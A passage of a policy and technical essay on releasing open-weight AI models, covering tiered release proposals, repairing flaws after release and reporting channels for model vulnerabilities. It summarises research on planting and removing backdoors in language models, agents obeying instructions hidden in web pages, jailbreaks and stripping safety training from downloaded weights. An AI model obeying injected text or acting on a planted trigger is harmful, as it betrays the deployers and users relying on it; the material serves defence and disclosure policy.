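In *Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan and colleagues object to the lack of a common standard for release, which lets one company withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. In 2025 Anthropic restricted its closed model Opus 4 because it might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the comparison shows inconsistent practice but not that R1 was more dangerous.

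They want government AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that its model meets the standard. The result would determine how it may release the model. Most models could still be fully open. Where a model exceeds the thresholds but would clearly benefit science, the developer could let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank vets researchers who want its medical data. Others could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment for experimenting without obtaining the weights. If no method of release is safe, the model "must not be released at all".

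Two later proposals have a similar structure.

| Proposal | Lowest risk | Middle | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Open weights | Downloads for verified researchers, sandboxes for others | No release |
| Toh and Jain | Open weights | Open or restricted weights, with identity checks and monitoring as capability rises | No public download; vetted organisations get controlled access |
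| Tse and colleagues | Open weights, with documentation and monitoring | Staged release or access for vetted users | Release suspended until a new evaluation |

Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds for others to define, so developers cannot yet use their proposal to determine which tier a model belongs to. The middle tier is also fragile, because if one verified researcher leaks the file, the developer has no more control over the model than after an open release. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but somebody has to pay to run them.

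Staged release also helps with vulnerability handling because, while a model runs only on the developer's servers, researchers can report flaws and the developer can correct them for everyone. Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3, offering wider access through its own servers after security partners had tested the model and before it published the weights. A mandatory period of server-only access would delay open weights by weeks or months without forbidding them, and would give outsiders more time to find flaws that the developer's tests had missed.

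### Amodei's statement

On 27 July 2026, Anthropic published a statement by Dario Amodei, who runs the company. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting one. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

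He instead proposed tighter controls on chips, action against companies that train models on a competitor's outputs at industrial scale, and mandatory safety testing. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He did not specify a capability threshold or what a developer should do about a flaw discovered later.

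Amodei believes open weights may carry more risk because developers can hardly monitor or restrict them, but he wants tests to settle the question. He rejected the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

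The value of mandatory testing depends on who does it and what happens when a model fails. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would provide little protection. If the model were closed, the centre could finish testing after release and ask for changes that reach every user, but the developer of an open-weight model could not change copies that people had already downloaded.

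### Entrenching the largest companies

Closed-model companies stand to gain from stricter rules for their open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

Amodei answered this charge by telling Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models.

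Such exemptions protect startups and universities, but not a large company whose open models compete directly with closed ones. A repair deadline can also burden that company more, because it has to persuade strangers to install each new version, while a closed developer only has to change its own servers. Treating both alike would favour closed models, even unintentionally, unless the duty for open weights ended once the releaser had published and announced a fix or mitigation.

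### Releasers abroad

Many leading open-weight models come from China, and a Chinese laboratory might ignore American or European rules. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

MacCarthy replies that most users still need a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He expects that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would avoid it. He would also make access to the US market conditional on following US safety rules, partly to give China a reason to cooperate. Amodei agrees that testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks China might accept limited cooperation, because preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is in its interest.

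MacCarthy's answer is weak against a determined attacker, who needs only one copy of the model and could get it over a file-sharing network, as Mistral AI distributed Mixtral. It is much stronger for vulnerability handling, because the ordinary companies that use the model most need warnings about its flaws, and they depend on hosts, cloud services and markets that governments can regulate. A foreign developer that wants their business has a reason to answer vulnerability reports. If it refuses, however, blocking its model does little for companies that have already built products on it.

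### Less outside scrutiny

Restricting open weights could also make AI harder to oversee. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that if governments restrict them without providing a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Countries without the chips to train their own models would lose one of their few ways to build AI capacity.

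Gomes's evidence is indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both cases show people getting around restrictions, but neither shows what happens when a developer withholds weights. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially for models with extreme capabilities, but he objects to restriction without an alternative. Tiered release partly meets that objection by offering sandboxes and verified access.

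Gomes also argues that restricting weights addresses only part of the problem, since researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Toh and Jain respond that a provider can detect such an attack and cut off the customer, which nobody can do with downloaded weights.

Researchers could lose more than Gomes' evidence shows. In the July 2026 letter, Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. CrowdStrike was able to test DeepSeek-R1's raw weights without asking DeepSeek. Under verified access, it might have needed DeepSeek's approval for research that criticised DeepSeek's own model.

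Open weights do not guarantee good scrutiny either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. Some use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder tests of their safeguards. A tiered system could require a safe harbour at every tier and let an independent body, rather than the developer, decide which researchers get access.

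## Which flaws can be fixed once the weights are public

A repair deadline makes sense only for flaws that the releaser can repair. Some flaws in open-weight models are as easy to fix as a bug in ordinary software, while others have no known fix. The value of a fix also depends on who holds the model, since a company that runs it honestly will want the corrected version but someone who downloaded it to cause harm can keep the old file.

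Most known flaws in released models belong to one of four kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Where the fault lies | Usual attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in file formats and loading code | A settings file that runs commands, as in NeMo | Files and code around the weights | Whoever supplies the file |
| Backdoors and tampering | A hidden trigger that makes a coding agent disclose credentials | The weights | Whoever trained or altered the model |
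| Weakness to jailbreaks and injected instructions | An agent that obeys text hidden in a web page | The weights | Whoever writes the prompt or the page |
| Removal of safeguards | A modified copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests | The weights of the copy | Whoever holds the copy |

People who remove a model's safeguards want them gone, so a fix would have to work against the person who controls the weights. With the other flaws, the person running the model is usually a victim, or would at least prefer a version without the flaw. The boundaries between these kinds of flaw are not exact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 writes weaker code when a prompt says the customers are Tibetan. This resembles a backdoor because certain words trigger it, but nobody has shown that anyone planted it.

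### File formats and loading code

Flaws in the file format or loading code are the easiest to fix, because the weights can stay the same. If a model is stored in an unsafe pickle-based file, the releaser can save the same weights as safetensors and delete the old file. If the loading code is at fault, the releaser can rewrite it. Both fixes take little work compared with training a model, and the model should give the same answers afterwards. The main risk is that older programs still need the old format.

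Users can sometimes protect themselves without waiting for the releaser. Nguyen and colleagues examined the code around 289 flagged models and found 553 places where a project loaded one in a way that matched its reported vulnerability. Of these, 533 involved files that can run code when opened. In 261 of those 533 cases, the developers had disabled or omitted a safety setting, so they could have protected themselves by loading the model differently. In the other 272, the loading function had no such setting, and the developers needed a safer file or a change to the library.

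Changes to libraries can reach the most people. Nguyen and colleagues found that tools as different as Keras, Ultralytics and Diffusers often download models through the same few Hugging Face functions. A check added to those functions would protect users of many tools at once, even when a model's releaser has disappeared.

An attacker can ignore all of this on their own computer, where a malicious file harms only them. It endangers others if they upload it again under another name, and only the host can deal with that.

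### Backdoors and tampering

If someone altered a model after its release, the original is still sound, and users can download it again. A backdoor in the original is harder to fix, because it is in the released weights. Retraining from scratch would help only if the releaser could find the training data responsible, and it would cost about as much as the first training run.

Cheaper methods work well when the defender knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in versions of two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Some made the model insult the user, others made it refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code. To remove a backdoor, they ran the model on prompts with and without the trigger and compared the average activity in each layer of the network. The difference gave them a direction,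 b, that represents the backdoor. They then edited the weight matrices, W, so that the layer could no longer write anything in that direction:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

In the simplest version, u is b. When Kim and colleagues tried this on one backdoor in Gemma, the rate of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse. They therefore set u to the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. This edit still removes the backdoor's component, since bᵀW′ is zero, but damages refusals much less.

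Before the edit, the triggers worked about 99% of the time in both models. Afterwards they worked 1.7% of the time in Gemma and 5% in Qwen3, and the models lost less than 1% of their capability on average. Ordinary further training on harmless examples left the triggers working 65% to 69% of the time. One rival method reduced the rate in Gemma to 5% but also reduced the model's capability by 14.8%. The edit needs neither the original training data nor a clean copy of the model, so a capable deployer could make it if the releaser did not. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports another test, in which removing 0.42% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero.

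A good vulnerability report has to explain how to reproduce the problem, so it gives the releaser what Kim and colleagues' method needs. A releaser that only suspects a backdoor has a harder task. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect approach on Qwen3-8B running as an agent with tools. They planted a backdoor and then took the role of a defender who did not know its trigger. The defender trained a second backdoor into the model and then removed that one through further training, hoping this would also remove the original.

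Across 115 experiments, adding a second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action instead. Training the model to remove the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. With the better of two training methods, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. A model that behaved normally could still contain traces of the original trigger, so a releaser using this method could say that the backdoor no longer worked in tests, but could not promise that it was gone.

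Attackers can also make backdoors harder to remove. When Huang and colleagues planted up to four at once, adding another erased only about 36% of the existing ones. But training out one backdoor whose trigger was known also disabled 52 of 60 others in the same models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in the layer that turns tokens into numbers. Two existing removal methods did not reliably eliminate it because they cleaned other parts of the model.

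The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, mostly in small models, so a releaser facing a real attack on a large model may get worse results. It is also unclear whether such methods would work on DeepSeek-R1. Its trigger words are known, but they make insecure code more frequent instead of producing one fixed response.

Few people would refuse a fix for a backdoor in their own model, since the backdoor threatens them. But the attacker can keep distributing the old version to others.

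### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

Neither open nor closed models reliably resist jailbreaks. Injected instructions are also hard to defend against, because a model receives its user's request and any document it reads as one sequence of text, and it can mistake part of the document for an order. A releaser can make attacks succeed less often by training the model further and publishing a new version. It can also publish a small add-on for the existing version, or a separate filter that checks prompts and answers.

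In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested an add-on that works somewhat like a software patch, made of 50 artificial tokens that the user's software puts in front of every prompt. The vendor trains these tokens to make the old model imitate a safer one, without changing the old model's weights. For Llama 2 7B, the patch adds only 0.003% to the parameter count, so the vendor could easily send it out between major releases. In tests on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, patched models came close to the safer models they imitated and stayed about as fluent.

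This kind of patch is the closest thing to an ordinary security update for a model's behaviour, but the vendor needs a safer model to imitate, and customers have to install the patch themselves. The tests covered general safety problems, so they don't show that a patch would stop someone who keeps inventing new jailbreaks. Any change that makes a model more cautious may also make it refuse harmless requests, so the releaser would have to test for that.

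Filters are easier to update, because the releaser can change one without touching the model, but anyone who runs the model themselves can easily switch off the filter or leave out the patch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still describes filters as useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as a safeguard that developers can build into products. If an honest company controls the model and puts a filter between it and customers, the customers cannot remove the filter, so fixes for jailbreaks can stop some deliberate misuse.

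The deployer is normally the victim of injected instructions, so it has strong reason to install a fix and to limit the agent's permissions in case the fix fails. A releaser without a good fix can still help by warning deployers which uses are unsafe, such as letting the model read strangers' email while it has access to private files.

Derivatives can inherit these weaknesses. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) tested text classifiers from Hugging Face and found that inputs that fooled a base model also fooled models fine-tuned from it 78.57% of the time on average. The figure may not apply to chat models, which are more complicated, but it is a reason to warn the makers of derivatives as well as the base model's users.

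### Removal of safeguards

No fix after release can stop a determined person from removing a model's safeguards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 configurations of each kind on each model and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

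Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter one reached 0.93, so size gave no protection.

Five of the 21 models had been trained to resist tampering. One method, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. They did not test models that had never learned the dangerous information.

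Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, including how to make safeguards harder to remove. Inventors often report that their defences survive thousands of steps of hostile training, but independent testers have confirmed survival for only several hundred. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

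Filtering the training data, one of the steps that Tse and colleagues recommend before release, works better than defences added later. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners found that models trained on filtered data could resist hostile training more than ten times as well. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. A releaser can't apply filtering to a model it has already published, so it would have to train a new one.

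People also weaken safeguards by accident, and releasers can do more to prevent this. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. They also tested a short training run in which 2% of the examples were harmful, a weaker attack that is closer to what a careless developer might do. Booster, a defence they tuned for this case, cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama model it cut the score only to 0.41. It did little against the strong attack on either model. Hardening a model before release may therefore protect some careless users even though it fails against malicious ones.

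After release, a releaser could offer a patch that restores the safeguards in models derived from the original. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extracted a direction linked to safe behaviour from a base model and packaged it as a small add-on for models from the same family. They tested it on other people's public models, scoring each on harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability. Across eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B, the average score was 4.2 points below the official chat version's, and the patch recovered 2.3 points, or about 55% of the gap. Safety alone improved by 8.5 points, more than the models had lost.

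The patch worked less well on a Qwen3 family, where it recovered about 36% of the loss, and gains in safety more often came with reduced general ability or extra refusals. Anyone can detach the patch, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that it resists a determined attacker. They also warn that publishing it carries a risk, since related methods can weaken refusals as well as strengthen them.

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) got much stronger results in a more favourable setting. They simulated harmful fine-tuning and trained a single patch for each base model to undo the damage at every stage. After fine-tuning on purely harmful examples, two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters responded safely to 2% to 18% of harmful requests. With the patch, they responded safely to all of them, and performance on ordinary tasks changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points.

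However, the patch is meant for companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers and never hand over the weights, so customers cannot remove it. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can leave it out. An honest maker of derivatives could still benefit from a patch like this, and the releaser is well placed to supply it.

A releaser learns little from a report that someone has removed its model's refusals, since people can remove them from every model that Hossain and colleagues tested. It would be more useful for the releaser to tell users before release how easily the safeguards can be removed. Few releasers do this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found tampering tests for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. They found no mention of training to resist tampering for any of the ten.

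### Whether fixes reach users

OpenAI could return its closed model GPT-4o to the previous version after a flawed update in April 2025. Casper and colleagues point out that the company had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

If a releaser publishes a corrected file instead, many users will not notice. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted about 524,000 changes to models but only 3,471 declared versions. Many of those changes were probably trivial, but if a model's name stays the same, users cannot tell from it whether the releaser has fixed a security flaw or a spelling mistake.

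Hugging Face advises users to pin a model by naming the exact revision they want. Pinning protects them if someone replaces the file with a malicious one, but it also keeps a flawed file in use until somebody changes the setting. The most careful deployers may therefore have the greatest need for a notice.

Old models also remain inside other software. Nguyen and colleagues found 68 flagged models in projects that produce software packages, mostly container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. An image that includes a model keeps the old copy until someone rebuilds the image.

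Derivatives are slow to change even when the fix is simple. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from the sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues studied, only four had moved to safetensors. Of the 419 derivatives of all the flagged models, 43 were also flagged. The true number may be higher because scanners miss some files, and most of the classifier's 24 derivatives had no scan result.

### A base model with 340 copies and derivatives

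Suppose a releaser publishes a model, and other people make 40 compressed copies and 300 fine-tuned derivatives of it. Of the derivatives, 100 are adapters, small files that work only with the base model, and 200 contain a full set of weights. A researcher then reports a backdoor in the base model. The releaser edits the weights, confirms that the trigger no longer works, and replaces the file. The numbers are invented. The table shows how the effect of the correction would differ between these groups.

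| Files | Number | Effect of the corrected base file | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | Fixed for new downloads | Existing users must download it again |
| Adapters | 100 | Fixed if the software fetches the new base | Makers should test each adapter with it |
| Compressed copies | 40 | None | Someone must compress the corrected model and test the result |
| Full derivatives | 200 | None | Makers must patch them or fine-tune the corrected model |

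At most 101 of the 341 files benefit directly, because the other 240 contain their own copies of the old weights. Further training may have erased the backdoor from some of the full derivatives, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would survive in many. If one in six makers acted, the same rate as for the sentiment classifier's derivatives, they would fix another 40 files and leave 200 unfixed. That rate comes from a single model and a much easier fix, so more than 200 could well remain unfixed.

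The number of files is also a poor measure of the number of users. One popular compressed copy may have more users than the base model, so a releaser with limited time should start with the copies that people download most.

Making a new compressed copy is fairly mechanical, but whoever makes it has to test it separately, because compression stores the weights with less precision and can change the model's behaviour. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the software packages that models recommended in shell commands. On one set of questions, the share of real packages with known vulnerabilities rose from 12.89% to 19.58% when the researchers compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to 4 bits per weight. Compression to 8 bits made little difference or slightly improved the results.

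The makers of full derivatives have more work to do. They can repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected base, if they still have the data and enough computing power, or try to transfer their old changes to it without retraining. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) proposes a way to transfer them, but notes that a large gap remains between transferred and fine-tuned models. The gap might be smaller here, since the corrected base would differ only slightly from the old one. The easiest option for makers would be a patch from the releaser that worked on every derivative. Han and Takahashi's results make such a patch plausible for weakened safeguards, but they did not test one on backdoors.

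If the fault were in a shared library instead, one update would protect everyone who installed it, whichever of the 341 files they used. If the file format were unsafe, someone would have to convert each file, but anyone could do so without the original training data. If some of the 300 derivatives were made to get around the base model's refusals, correcting the base model would make no difference to them.

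### What hosts can add

A host can see the base model and many of its derivatives, so it can help with fixes the releaser cannot deliver alone.

**Signing.** Microsoft and NVIDIA already tell companies to check model signatures. This matters particularly after a flaw becomes public, when an attacker could upload a malicious file and call it the corrected version. But Nguyen and colleagues note that nothing currently ties a model's name to a verified fingerprint of its file. Few people will check signatures by hand, so the download software would have to do it automatically for signing to protect most users.

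Hugging Face displays results from outside scanners, including one from the security company Protect AI, which had carried out 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. Scanners are good at finding suspicious code in model files, although researchers have hidden code from at least one of them. They are much less useful for finding flaws in a model's behaviour. A scanner that only looks for code would miss a backdoor in the weights of a safetensors file.

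**Notices.** Many makers of derivatives name the base model in a tag on their model's page. When a releaser reports a flaw, the host could use these tags to put a warning on each tagged derivative and notify its maker. The warning should say that the derivative may be affected, since further training sometimes removes a flaw. Nguyen and colleagues suggest machine-readable records of model vulnerabilities, which would let hosts and tools pass on such warnings automatically.

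Some makers leave out the tag, and techniques for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights cannot yet supply the missing information. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing every model on Hugging Face this way would take millions of pairwise comparisons. The techniques also work poorly on merged models. Watermarks in the weights could help, but compression, fine-tuning or merging can make current ones undetectable.

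A warning on a web page also does not reach a program that downloads the model automatically. Software developers have tools such as npm audit and Dependabot, which alert them when their project uses a component with a known vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models. Hugging Face could start by adding a warning to the download functions that many tools share, shown whenever someone loads a flagged model.

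Removing a model can at least slow its spread. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers also publish a safer replacement, so that the harmful version becomes obsolete sooner. Removal is clearly right for a file that installs malware, but removing a useful model with an ordinary flaw could break products that download the file and make it harder for researchers to check the fix. A host could instead make the corrected version the default and keep the old one behind a warning.

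Hosts can also remove models that people have modified for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models exist specifically to get around safeguards. Removing them would make them harder for casual users to find, but someone with the original weights and a little technical skill can make another.

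## Who receives reports and when a flaw is made public

A host can put warnings on a model and its derivatives only if somebody tells it about the flaw. With ordinary software, the finder normally reports a flaw to the vendor. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model may have to choose between the releaser, the maker of a derivative, the company whose product showed the flaw, and the host. Some of these will have no address for reports or will reject reports about model behavior. Once the right people know about the flaw, they have to decide when to make it public. Software companies usually wait for a fix, but some flaws in weights may never have one.

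### From Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to FLARE-AI

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) was an early attempt to adapt software disclosure to models. It starts from the fact that everyone expects a model to make mistakes. If someone reports that one spam email got past a filter, the vendor can do little except add the email to its training data. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is far more useful. Between these extremes, the finder needs enough fairly chosen examples to show that the model does worse than its users already expect.

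Cattell and colleagues count any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope as a flaw, and would have developers record that intent and scope in the model card. DeepSeek-R1's weaker code for Tibetan customers would qualify, since no developer would list that as a purpose. A developer could avoid reports by describing a very narrow purpose, so Cattell and colleagues would extend the scope to common uses the developer had not foreseen and let an independent panel settle disputes. Organisers tried a version of this at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference, according to Longpre and colleagues. Participants received detailed model cards and submitted reports with statistical evidence, and a panel ruled on disagreements.

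*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the twelve systems accept anonymous reports, while nine offer a route to publication and eight coordinate with other organisations. Their forms range from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for MITRE. Finders wanted short forms, while the developers and coordinators who receive reports wanted more detail.

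Several researchers had asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer's models. Often the only option was to fill in a separate form for each developer. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single one. Senders first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities and accepts nothing further, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. For example, questions about attackers appear when an attacker could use the flaw, but not when the sender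 is reporting an accident. Senders must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

The software then turns the answers into a machine-readable file. When the sender names a model, FLARE-AI adds the model's developer to a list of suggested recipients, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases. The sender chooses who gets the report, and the software delivers it by email or directly into the recipients' systems. Senders can also download the file and distribute it themselves. FLARE-AI does not need to keep a copy.

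This routing works less well for open weights. If a sender names a derivative, the releaser of the base model also needs the report. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work, so the sender has to know which base model the derivative came from and add its releaser by hand. Developers also told the team that they need to know the exact version and how the user accessed the model, whereas most existing forms identify the model only by name. For a downloaded model, the equivalent would be the exact file, including whether anyone had compressed it.

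There is little evidence yet on how FLARE-AI performs. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had previously found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model. The public site was running as a demonstration in July 2026, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The tool cannot make recipients respond to reports, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

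### The dispute over jailbreak reports

Some developers refuse reports of jailbreaks on principle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that this leaves researchers with nowhere to report dangerous findings. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, Barton-Cooper as an independent researcher and Gleave as head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large companies.

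OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into these programmes and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company grades their findings against criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are resolved. It is unclear whether participants may tell another developer whose model has the same weakness.

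Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with screenshots of the model giving instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

The severity of flaws is also disputed. A company that advertises how well its model withstands attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a finding one developer considers critical may barely interest another developer. They want developers to publish their severity criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A common scale is starting to emerge for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic published it after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

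Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers that people flag bad answers inside its products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) finds two further reasons in Google's policy, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's in-product buttons for flagging answers, which gave them no way to describe a jailbreak method and no confirmation that anyone had read the complaint.

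Google's position is not unusual. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. Companies were far more willing to accept reports of familiar security failures, such as one customer reading another's data. When they refused other reports, they most often said that the behaviour was expected or had no demonstrable effect on security. OpenAI said that such problems are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly.

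The argument about fixes is stronger for open weights than for Google's own chatbot, because a releaser cannot make anyone install a better filter. The argument about the user's own session is weaker, at least for injected instructions, because someone other than the user writes the hidden text and the user is harmed by it.

Even when a releaser cannot fix a jailbreak, it can warn the companies that run the model and use the finding when it trains the next one. The confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise would do more damage with open weights, because deployers have to do much of the repair and cannot act on a finding that the agreement keeps from them. When the developer runs the model on its own servers, keeping the finding secret during the repair protects users.

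Anthropic has a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to extend this approach to all developers. It would grade reports by one standard, notify every affected developer under a limited embargo, and publish figures on how long fixes take. Participating developers would pay for it, which suits a handful of large companies better than the thousands of people who make derivatives. But the clearinghouse could warn deployers about a derivative even if its maker never joined.

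### Where a finder can send a report

Most of what is known about releasers' reporting channels concerns company-wide programmes, and a programme that covers a chatbot may not cover weights running on someone else's computer. Meta accepts reports about its language models if they show a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. Its programme page also lists "Open source" among eligible products. However, Meta rejects reports about problems outside its control, which could exclude a flaw that someone else introduced by fine-tuning Llama.

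Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) records that DeepSeek had no such bounty in July 2025. A company without a bounty may still read reports sent by email, but a finder has less reason to expect an answer. NVIDIA includes some AI flaws in its general security policy, and Piao and colleagues group it with companies that list what they accept but give little explanation.

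Finders can also report flaws to organisations that cover many companies' models. 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, lists Meta's Llama and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research project. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects reports about security, ethics and performance.

| Recipient | Reports about model behaviour | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Privacy and security problems; jailbreaks excluded | Confirms receipt, with no deadline for a further reply |
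| Google | Several attacks on models, including prompt attacks; jailbreaks excluded | No acknowledgement of answers flagged inside its products |
| OpenAI | Harmful content, through a form; jailbreaks that help with weapons of mass destruction, through a bounty | Bounty requires acceptance and a confidentiality agreement |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks and other flaws, depending on the model | Coordinates with affected companies |
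| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Accepts anonymous reports and coordinates between companies |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | Public database; does not coordinate |

Some of these programmes list categories that apply only to closed models. Under its 2023 criteria, Google rewarded people who worked out a confidential model's weights but excluded models that were not confidential. 0DIN likewise marks the disclosure of weights as not applicable to BLOOM. These exclusions are sensible, but they remove one of the few model flaws that companies almost always accept. Piao and colleagues found ten policies that mentioned model extraction, and nine of them counted it as a vulnerability.

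About 65% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws gave a definite time for a reply, compared with 31% of the others. Meta says it ranks reports by risk because it receives so many. It paid bounties on nearly 600 of the almost 10,000 reports it received in 2024, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025).

The security partners that tested GLM-5.3 before its release briefly had a better way to report flaws. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and a partner who found a flaw in that time could get it corrected before anyone downloaded them. Someone who was not a partner, or who found the same flaw a month later, would need a permanent address for reports.

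### One flaw in a base model and its derivatives

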